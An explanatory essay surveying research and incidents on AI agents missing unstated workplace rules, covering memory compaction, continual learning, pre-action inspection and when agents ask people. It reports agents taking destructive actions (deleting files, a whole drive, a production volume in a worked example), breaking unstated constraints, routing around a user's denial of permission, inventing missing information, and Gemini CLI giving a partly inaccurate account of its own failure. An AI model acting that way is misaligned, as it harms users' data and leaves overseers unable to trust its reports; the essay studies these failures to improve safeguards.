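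The work survived because the agent could reread its files, but the rules existed only in the prompt. Real sessions between developers and agents showed the same difference. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits such as "don't touch this". The Friday rule is such a limit. Compaction therefore looks safer in benchmarks with a fixed goal and files on disk than it is in a conversation where the user keeps adding conditions.

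The model that writes the summary can't know which details will matter later. *KVMem* (2026) argues formally that two different histories can produce the same summary, because a summary is shorter than the history it replaces. Suppose the manager mentioned Fridays in one session but not in another, and both summaries read "renewal notice drafted, waiting for approval." The agent then can't tell the sessions apart. Agents also tend to treat compressed summaries as authoritative, as Liu observes, so they have little reason to check the original history.

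Telling the model to preserve the rules helps only partly. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to compress a text but keep the safety rules in it, 53% of the rules survived one round of compression and 10% survived five.

Compaction does little harm if the summary keeps the rules. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared agents that had the full history, a summary that kept the user's limits, and a summary that omitted them. None of the five models exceeded its limits with the full history or the faithful summary, and all of them did so substantially more often when the limits were missing. A harness could therefore copy the limits word for word into each new context, a technique that *Governance Decay* (2026) calls constraint pinning. This is straightforward for rules in a file or system prompt, but the harness has to recognize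 a rule typed in the middle of a conversation before it can copy it.

### Patel, Amodei and learning on the job

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ran into these limits as a user. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website, he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for jobs such as picking clips from transcripts. He rated the models' work five out of ten and couldn't train them to do better, as he could a human editor. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

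Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending the student away at the first mistake, and handing the next student written notes on what went wrong. He argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however much the notes were refined. Models did learn within a session, and after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model made better suggestions for later ones, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. He doubted that summaries would solve the problem outside software. Even in software, he had seen Claude Code undo an optimization they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

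Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap was one of degree. People on the job mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could work the same way. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and need more examples to learn, but they are improving on both counts. He also thought that ordinary further training would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company had made such training easy to use. Another forecaster, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, put the even-odds date at the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up AI research.

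By December 2025, Patel expected an early version of continual learning within about a year but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, according to his later essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different answer in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He described broad training as something between evolution and human learning, and learning within the context window as a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job. He said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He thought broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure. He also said there was a good chance that continual learning by a single model would arrive within one or two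 years. Patel objected that models reportedly get worse as the context grows. Amodei replied that longer contexts are an engineering problem that needs no new research.

Their most useful exchange was about programming. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programmers have an external memory, the code, which most other jobs lack. Amodei thought this supported his point, because a model that reads the code learns in one session what a new engineer learns in six months. A model that edited Patel's videos could likewise study his earlier interviews, the audience's comments and the history of his edits, and ask him and his staff questions.

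This would work to the extent that the knowledge exists in a form the model can read or somebody can supply it on request. An agent that read five years of the invented company's email might notice that nobody writes to one client on Fridays. It couldn't tell from the messages whether this was a rule or a coincidence, and it would have to notice the pattern before it could ask. Developers in METR's first trial found a smaller version of this problem in code, when the model didn't know why a particular line had to stay. Changing the weights wouldn't help either, because a model that learned as well as a person would still have to be told the Friday rule or see an event that revealed it.

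### Tests of learning over time

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of related problems in six fields, including software and disease forecasting. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works needs fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

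The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience to separate learning from general ability. They defined normalized gain as the increase in average score that came with experience, divided by the largest increase possible. A gain of 100% would mean that the system averaged a perfect score with experience.

| What the system kept | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
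| Entire history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| History, compacted by Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Entire history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Extracted facts, searched by Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Simply keeping everything worked as well as or better than most of the specialized memory systems, which fits Amodei's view. Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and several of the differences are within the margin of error. But even the best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement, which fits Patel's view. The sequences had at most 90 problems, so they resemble a newcomer's first weeks more than six months in a job.

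Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, simulated an office more directly. Their agent is a trainee who gets between two and six tasks at once, such as checking transactions or attending a meeting, and has to find out facts left out of its instructions. To test learning, the researchers wrote 50 two-day scenarios in which both days had the same types of task in the same order, but with different details. After the first day, the agent learned which steps it had missed, wrote down lessons and used them on the second.

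The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 with GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 with DeepSeek-R1. Scores on hard tasks rose by 0.04 and 0.03 respectively, but scores on easy tasks fell by 0.11 and 0.12. Fu and colleagues explain that the agent made few mistakes on easy tasks, so it had few lessons, and these misled it when something went wrong at a different step the next day. They compared two different days instead of running the second day with and without the lessons, so a harder second day could account for some of the drop. Both models were old by 2026.

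In another test, people gave GPT-4o increasingly detailed hints on a set of hard tasks, and its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. Practice without hints added only 0.04. The hints were specific to the tasks, which favours them in this comparison, but the result suggests that the model was much better at using the right information than at working it out from its failures.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on harder work. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in one professional role, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Later assignments may depend on a user's preferences, a file or a method from earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it had a second attempt after feedback. The median combination passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.33%.

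That decline could come from the benchmark's design rather than a failure to learn. An agent that passed each assignment 62.5% of the time, regardless of the others, would finish all five in about 9.5% of tasks. Later assignments also have longer checklists. The benchmark's developers point out that the way to measure what retained knowledge contributed is to run the same agents with their memory reset before each task, but nobody did this. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. Its agents write and revise their own skills over five streams of 100 subtasks, and the researchers compare the results with independent runs.

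Agents' performance depends on the harness as well as the model. Six models passed an average of 28.17% of the assignments in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.75% in the OpenClaw harness. The two harnesses differ in more than memory, so the gap may not be due to memory alone.

All of these are simulations. Google's Team Agent worked with real teams for months, but Qadri and colleagues did not set out to measure whether it got better at its job.

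### Memories that do harm

Memories go out of date just as context files do. In the database task, Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. With Sonnet, the system that kept its own notes carried knowledge across a change best, but it adapted less well to new information than the system that kept the entire history. A company can limit the damage by requiring a date, a source and an expiry date on each note, as with the entries on the code freeze and the production database. The Friday note would then lapse or come up for review, perhaps before it delayed a reply to the client's new contact until Monday.

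Agents also draw general rules from single events, and Asawa and colleagues found that memory modules introduced false generalizations of this kind. If the agent records the manager's remark about one client as "don't email clients on Fridays", other clients who write on a Friday wait until Monday for an answer. A new employee who made the same mistake would soon see colleagues emailing clients on a Friday, but the manager has to read the agent's notes to catch its error.

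Knowing the reason behind a rule helps an agent apply and revise it, but the reason may be private. An agent that stores "the contact has medical treatment on Fridays" may repeat this to one of the contact's coworkers who asks why an email is late. Team Agent's users worried about this kind of leak. A note saying that she is away on Fridays and that others read her mail would be nearly as useful.

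Weight updates would make this harder to control, because a company can delete a line from a notes file but can't easily find and remove one fact from a model's weights. Patel expects models that learn on the job to combine what all their copies learn, which he sees as a great advantage over people. If one such model served many companies, a fact it learned about one company's client could appear in its work for another.

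## Inspecting the environment before acting

An agent can sometimes find a fact in a company's systems that nobody has written down or told it. Suppose no document mentions that the company's invoicing job uses an old database, but the job logs in to it at two every morning. If the database server records the time and account of each login, an agent that reads last week's records will find seven logins from the invoicing job, even if no colleague remembers the connection.

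### A check for commands that nobody can undo

The following check suits any command that permanently deletes or overwrites something:

1. Look up the target in the record that staff rely on, such as the server inventory, and copy its identifier from there. Treat the name in the request only as a clue.
2. List what depends on the target, such as servers, scheduled jobs and other teams' applications.
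3. Look for recent use, over a period long enough to include monthly jobs.
4. Find the backups, make sure they would survive the command, and find out when somebody last restored one.
5. Write down what the command should change, then make a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it.
6. Compare the dry run with the written expectation.
7. If anything differs, stop and report it.
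8. Otherwise run the command, then read the state of the system again to see whether the right things changed and nothing else did.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to delete the staging server's storage volume, a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider, because it costs too much. The server has held production data since last year's outage, but the agent starts out wrongly believing that the volume holds a small test copy and that its backups are somewhere else.

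| What the agent checks | What it finds | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Volume 7714, role "production" | The volume isn't a test copy |
| Dependencies | The website and the invoicing job connect to its database | Live systems need the volume |
| Recent use | Customer orders from the past minute | People are using the data now |
| Backups | Fourteen nightly copies, all on volume 7714 | Deleting the volume would delete its backups |
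| Dry run | One volume of 640 GB and 14 backups | The command would remove far more than the 20 GB the agent expected |
| State after deletion | The website returns errors | The volume was live, but it is now gone |

Checking the inventory would correct the agent's belief that this is a test copy only if somebody had updated the record after the outage. Otherwise, the record would still describe it as a test copy, and the agent would discover the truth only when it listed the connections. The two checks complement each other because people have to keep an inventory up to date, while connections and writes happen whenever the system runs. At PocketOS, looking up the volume's ID would probably have been enough.

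The agent would keep its mistaken belief about the backups until it looked for them. It has to write down what it expects before the dry run, because a model that sees "640 GB" first can easily come up with a reason why a test copy would be that large.

Checking afterwards is more useful if the agent's first step is reversible. The experienced colleague in the database example switches off access for a month before deleting anything. If the website fails, an engineer can switch access back on.

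### When the dry run differs from the real command

Some cloud services offer a dry run that checks only whether the caller has permission to delete a volume. The agent has to find out for itself what the deletion would remove.

A dry run can also miss an error that arises between it and the real command. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, describes how a path passed between two Windows command interpreters with certain quotation marks can be shortened to the root of the drive. A command to delete one folder then deletes far more and bypasses the Recycle Bin. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, another user reports having to reinstall Windows after an agent tried to remove an empty folder.

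The agent in that report had chosen the right folder and knew enough about it. Printing the path first would have revealed the error only if the print command had gone through the same two interpreters.

Adversa AI, a security vendor, reviewed agent incidents and concluded that the model's intention was usually correct. It traces the damage to details such as quotation marks and misread exit codes, the numbers that commands return to signal success or failure. A vendor has reasons to emphasize technical faults, but the Windows reports fit its account, and better knowledge of the organization would not have prevented those incidents.

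### Files moved into a folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He published an account titled "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files". AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to it and to what he presented as the full session. The press coverage relies on his account. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* summarizes an article from Mashable, and Google did not respond to Mashable.

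WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) describes a user who asked Gemini CLI to move the files from his Claude coding experiments to another folder. The agent could not rename the existing folder, so it tried to create a new one. That command failed, but the agent continued as if the new folder existed and began moving files into it.

When the destination of a Windows move command doesn't exist, Windows uses it as a new name for the file. The first file therefore got the name intended for the folder. Each later file got the same name and replaced the one before it, so only the last file was left.

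The agent tried to reverse the moves, failed, and told him it had lost his data. Its message, which appears on frontpage, a site that copies discussions from the forum Hacker News, was only partly reliable, like the other agents' confessions. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", which agrees with the other accounts. But it also wrote that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location", when the files had overwritten one another.

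The agent's error came from not knowing the current state of the disk, which its own command had failed to change, rather than from missing a fact about an organization. *ai coding tools delete real user data in serious error* quotes Anuraag Gupta's diagnosis, "the absence of a 'read-after-write' verification step", meaning that the agent never checked the result of its command.

Listing the parent folder would have shown that the new folder was missing. Even after the first move, a listing would have been in time, because that move had only renamed the file. An exit code is a less reliable check, since a harness can misread it or fail to pass it on.

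Verification can also help after a mistake if someone has saved an earlier version. In the same discussion, a commenter posted part of a session in which Claude deleted a program's main source file while tidying up. Claude noticed the error and restored the file from version control. It could do this because the commenter had told it to save a version after every terminal command.

### Whether agents look for unstated requirements

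*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents find requirements that users don't state but that the agents could discover. Its 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone. Each has a short request, three to five apps or settings that the agent can use, and at least three hidden rules about how the phone behaves. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by applying the agent's actions to a written description of the phone's state. The agent has up to 50 steps and can't ask the user anything. GPT-5.2 then checks the result against a list of requirements, usually three to five, and the agent passes only if it meets them all.

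In one scenario, a user wants help with captions during a lecture. The phone is playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, but Gemini 3 Flash first looked up where the phone was playing and then changed the settings on the Apple TV. Across eight models, agents skipped this lookup in 73% of scenarios of this type. In a scenario closer to office work, agents had to archive old documents, some with the status "pending_legal", and 68% of the agents never checked the status.

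The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, give or take 6.8 points. It met an average of 72.7% of the requirements, so it often met most of a scenario's requirements but not all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, 50.0%, on the 56 scenarios about irreversible harm.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Giving six models more time to reason changed their pass rates by −3.4 to +1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. More reasoning had a large effect in one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, but in that test the search result had already mentioned a second record. Extra reasoning may help an agent more with following up a clue than with looking for one.

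These pass rates don't measure how well agents handle ordinary requests, because the researchers made scenarios harder until a model failed and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Every scenario was therefore solvable, but some required specialist knowledge, such as which languages the phone's live captions support. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report high agreement between GPT-5.2 and human judges without giving a figure. All 16 models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

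### Side effects that the tools do not report

In the iPhone scenarios, agents could usually have found what they needed by looking first. In *World of Workflows*, Lakshya Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems where a valid action sets off changes that the agent doesn't see. (This Gupta is not the user who lost his files.) They used ServiceNow, which companies use to manage equipment, user accounts and technical problems. Their copy had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, automatic procedures that start when data changes.

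Suppose a rule forbids giving equipment to anyone whose security clearance is too low for it. The agent assigns two items to an employee with sufficient clearance. The first brings the number of items she holds above three, so a workflow lowers her clearance by one level. Another workflow takes away any equipment she isn't cleared to hold. The second assignment may now break the rule, although both looked valid when the agent planned them and the tool reported success each time.

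Four models attempted 50 tasks of this kind, which took about 13 actions each. The models saw only the tools' replies in one condition, and in the other they also saw an audit log listing the old and new value of every changed field.

| Model | Completed without breaking a rule, replies only | With audit log | Cost per task, replies only | With audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% | $0.14 | $0.41 |
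| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% | $0.41 | $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% | $1.79 | $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% | $3.08 | $5.00 |

Without the log, the models reached the stated goal in 22% to 38% of tasks, but they usually broke a rule on the way. The log helped every model, though with only 50 tasks, each task accounts for 2%. Even with the log, agents lost track of records that changed several times, and they generally didn't try to reverse violations.

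Gupta and colleagues also had models predict the audit log from an action. They scored each prediction by dividing the number of correctly predicted changes by the number of changes in either the prediction or the real log. The best average was 22%, so a model's general knowledge of such software is a poor substitute for reading what happened. The researchers suggest that agents learn a system's hidden rules by making small test changes and watching the effects. A test change on a live system can set off a workflow, so it is safer to test on a copy.

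The results come from one system and five variations on each of ten task templates, which experts wrote to trigger violations. They show how agents handle such traps, but not how often the traps occur in an ordinary company.

### Whether inspection can become a habit

Prompts can make agents inspect more. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, context files that asked for tests had this effect. But when Gupta and colleagues told their agents to report tasks that the rules made impossible, none identified them correctly. Running a test is a specific action, but to report an impossible task, an agent must first find the conflict. Telling an agent to list all connections to a database before archiving it is therefore more likely to work than telling it to be careful. The agent may still follow the instruction less as a long session goes on, as happened with the rule about comments in McMillan's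 tests.

A harness can inspect the environment itself, so the agent doesn't have to remember to do it. The audit-log condition in effect tested this, because the agents received the log without having to look for it. A harness could also list a folder after every move, or add the server's name and role to the output of every command, which would give an agent the cue that GitLab planned to give its engineers. But the check has to cover every way of producing the same result. In the session that wiped the C: drive, the harness recorded the user's approval for deleting a single file, but no decision for the command that deleted the drive.

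A third possibility is training. Gupta and colleagues propose training agents to predict the audit log before acting and to correct themselves when the real log differs. They built their benchmark for evaluation and leave that training to future work. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suspect that some newer models did worse in their test because of differences in training emphasis, but they didn't check this.

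### What it costs to look

The audit logs made tasks 1.6 to 2.9 times as expensive, adding between 23 cents and $1.92 per task. That is worth paying only before some actions. A $2 check that prevents a $10,000 loss once in 5,000 uses just breaks even. Deleting a scratch table that the agent made ten minutes ago doesn't justify eight steps of inspection, though checking the table's identifier takes almost no effort.

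Too much inspection can make an agent less reliable. Models spotted violations well when a session contained only one, but struggled when it contained several. The sessions with several violations averaged 109,000 tokens, against 53,000 for the others, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the length partly explains the difference. A narrow query, such as one for the accounts that logged in during the past 35 days, gives an agent less to read than a full log.

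Restoring a backup to test it can take hours, as it did at GitLab, so the agent should usually check when somebody last tested a restore instead. It should also check a command's target again immediately before running it, since the target can change while the agent works. In the DataTalks.Club accident, the agent itself had replaced the file that determined what its command would delete.

### What leaves no trace

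If somebody announces a freeze in a meeting and nobody adds it to the calendar, the agent sees the same empty calendar it would see in a week without a freeze. Zhao and colleagues' proof applies here. The same problem arises with the manager's private expectations, since an agent that reads the storage bill can't learn from it that she hopes the bill will fall this month.

Labels and logs can also mislead together. Suppose a database is labeled "archive" and its login records, which go back 90 days, are empty. An accountant may still open it every January to prepare the tax return. The agent can report that it found no logins in the past 90 days, but it can't conclude that nobody uses the database.

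An agent may find a clear trace and still not know what to do. The login records show that the invoicing job connects every night, but not whether the company still relies on its invoices or replaced the job months ago and forgot to switch it off.

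## Asking a person before acting

If login records don't show whether the company still needs the invoicing job, someone in accounts can tell the agent in one sentence. Asking takes a few minutes of that person's time and holds up the agent until they reply, so an agent that asked about everything would save nobody any work.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has misread the task or the situation, *L* the loss if it acts on that misreading, *q* the chance that the person's answer catches the error, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, an error gets through only if the answer misses it, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L, and the company pays c. Asking pays when the saving is larger than the cost:

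p × q × L > c

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides c, the burden of asking, into three parts: the person's broken concentration, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. It says that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information exceeds c, but leaves the full calculation to future work. The figures below are invented.

| | Reword a heading in an internal report | Delete a database |
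|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a misreading | 20% | 2% |
| L, loss if the agent acts on it | $5 | $200,000 |
| q, chance that the answer catches it | 90% | 90% |
| p × q × L, value of asking | $0.90 | $3,600 |
| c, cost of interrupting | $8 | $8 |
| Ask first? | No | Yes |

The agent is ten times more likely to be wrong about the heading, but anyone can change a heading back in a minute, so it should make the edit and mention it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, treats stating an assumption and proceeding as a separate response from asking or showing no sign of having noticed a gap. A stated assumption takes only a moment to read, but it protects the person only if she reads it while she can still undo the action.

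### Approval fatigue

The 90% in the table applies to a person who reads the question carefully. For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

If 97% of commands are safe, an attentive user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out what users miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

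The next table applies those rates to the database deletion, with p still at 2% and c at $8.

| q | Value of asking | Expected loss that remains | Smallest loss worth a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3,600 | $400 | $444 |
| 17% | $680 | $3,320 | $2,353 |
| 5% | $200 | $3,800 | $8,000 |

Asking the user before a deletion this damaging is worthwhile even if they catch only one error in twenty. But asking then removes only 5% of the risk, and a company that counts it as a safeguard will greatly overestimate how safe it is.

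Trivial prompts also make later ones less useful. If 50 of them lower q from 17% to 5% before the agent proposes the deletion, they reduce the value of asking about it by $480. That is nearly $10 per trivial prompt, more than the $8 each interruption costs directly. This assumes that the prompts cause all of the decline, although some of it may come from tiredness or haste to finish.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check that, in its own test, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a study environment, where none of their own data was at risk. People may be more careful with their employer's production database, though nobody has measured how much more.

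### What the person sees

Some approvals fail because the prompt doesn't contain what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run *python3 setup.py* looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

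*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action at all. The prompt "Delete volume 7714?" describes the command accurately, but the person deciding also needs to know that the volume holds orders customers placed in the past minute.

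Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether a user can recover from the action. An agent that has inspected the volume could also write that the volume holds live orders, that deleting it would delete its 14 backups, and that nobody could restore any of it. With that information, even a manager who knows nothing about volumes would probably refuse.

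People seem to engage more with some requests than with others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual commands. This may just be because plans need more changes, and a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, a user can compare the aim described in a plan with her own, whereas she first has to work out the aim of a command.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. That is useful if the user objected to one tool, but if she objected to the whole idea, the agent will carry on doing what she tried to stop. A good permission prompt therefore lets the user explain why she refused.

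### What agents ask about

Asking a person helps only if the question reaches someone. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues counted how often agents asked when information was missing and examined what a full answer might have changed.

The benchmark has 48 practical tasks, such as setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and scheduling a meeting. One version of each task gives complete instructions. In the other six, the goal (what to produce), the context (which sources, people or tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not open or do) are ambiguous or missing.

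Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, and the harnesses were Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. A run counted as a success only if a program found that the agent had produced the required result by the required steps (completion) and had avoided forbidden tools and data (compliance).

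| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs that asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
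| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the instructions left out the goal, agents mostly failed to finish, and they asked a question in nearly a third of runs. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but they broke the unstated rules nearly every time and asked a question in fewer than one run in twenty. An agent soon gets stuck if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish the task without knowing what is prohibited.

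The last column is an estimate. For each run in which the agent asked, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task, and they left the other runs unchanged. When constraints were missing, the substituted results averaged 64.8% success. The agent asked in only 4.9% of these runs, so the estimated success rate rises by 0.049 × 0.648, or about 3.2 points. If the agent had asked in every run, the same method would have given 76.5%, the success rate with complete instructions. Nearly all of the possible improvement was therefore in runs where the agent didn't ask.

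The zero needs some caution because the benchmark scored agents on rules that nobody had told them. It shows that agents don't guess such rules, not that they disobey them. The versions without constraints also removed warnings from the descriptions of the forbidden tools. In the meeting task, the request even included the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", but that material was off limits, so an agent that followed the instruction failed.

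Nobody answered the agents' questions, and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask for a missing goal counted as not having completed the task. The estimate corrects for this, but it assumes a complete answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking, so it is probably too generous about constraints. Runs also stopped after 300 seconds, which cut off between 3.9% and 9.5% of them, depending on the instructions. Excluding those runs doesn't change the result of zero.

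The harness affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Changing the harness may make a company's agents ask more often, though Huang and colleagues didn't isolate which feature of NullClaw was responsible.

### What happens when somebody answers

Two other benchmarks give agents a simulated user who replies. Pu and colleagues took tasks from three existing benchmarks, deleted parts of the instructions and kept 285 of the resulting variants. They then ran the agents with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model played the user.

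On 100 variants that involved using outside services, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% without the tool and 78% with it. GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 39% to 71%. A model succeeded on a variant if at least one of its three attempts passed. All three models had done much better on the original tasks, but that drop is partly due to selection, because Pu and colleagues picked original tasks that leading models could solve and then kept a quota of variants on which agents had always failed. The improvement with the tool is more informative than the drop.

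GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, yet both gained 32 points. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing.

Pu and colleagues also varied c by telling Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average score for partial progress |
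|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent responded sensibly to a stated cost. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, and going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3 more. Most of the benefit came from the first questions, so a manager who limits her agent to two questions a day may lose less than she fears, if the agent picks the right two. The experiment tested only one model, and its simulated user always knew the answer.

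*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of exchange between agent and user. Its 516 tasks take place in nine simulated everyday apps, including shopping and payment services. An agent may have to ask which of several shirts the user wants to return, report that the larger size is out of stock, or check before paying a price that has gone up. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. GPT-5.5's rate rose to 78.1% when it had all of the user's information from the start and fell to 12.8% when the user refused to answer.

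The gap between 41.8% and 78.1% comes from the asking, and Chen and colleagues list ways it went wrong. Some agents never noticed the problem. Others noticed it but made up the missing information, or asked so vaguely that the user couldn't help. Some applied a good answer but forgot a requirement from the original request, and others asked several questions at once and matched the replies to the wrong ones. The q in the formula therefore depends on the agent as well as the person. If the question is clear 80% of the time, the person knows the answer 80% of the time and the agent applies it correctly 80% of the time, q is about 51%, assuming the three are independent.

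### Training agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. They use reinforcement learning to teach how to ask and when to ask separately. To teach how, they reward questions whose replies raise the probability that a fixed copy of a model gives to the correct answer. To teach when, they add a reward or penalty at the end, depending on whether the request was ambiguous.

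*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses a similar measure, which scores a question by how far the exchange moves the model's belief toward the user's true goal. Neither measure includes L, so a question about the color of a chart can score as highly as one about which database to delete, if both replies resolve the model's uncertainty.

Other projects report clear gains:

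- *SpeakRL* (2025) reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's and about 5% higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.
- *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model for software tasks that performed as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1. Its training favored questions that mattered to the task and that a typical user could answer.
- *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and complete. The overall figure is the lower of the two, which implies that the agent asked needlessly about at least 16% of the complete instructions.

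These methods need examples in which the trainers know what information is missing. They can teach a model to notice that "the report" might mean either of two reports, but not that one company's engineers send a list of tables before deleting any, because nothing ambiguous in a request would point to that habit.

### Gaps that nobody suspects

The formula uses the true value of p, but an agent has only its own estimate. If the request looks complete and the agent is certain of its reading, it estimates p as zero, so p × q × L is zero however large L is. Norms are the hardest case, because an agent that has never heard of a rule against emailing one client on Fridays has no reason to ask whether one exists.

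Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas removing the information entirely sometimes let them notice that something was missing. The manager's "old database" is similarly vague.

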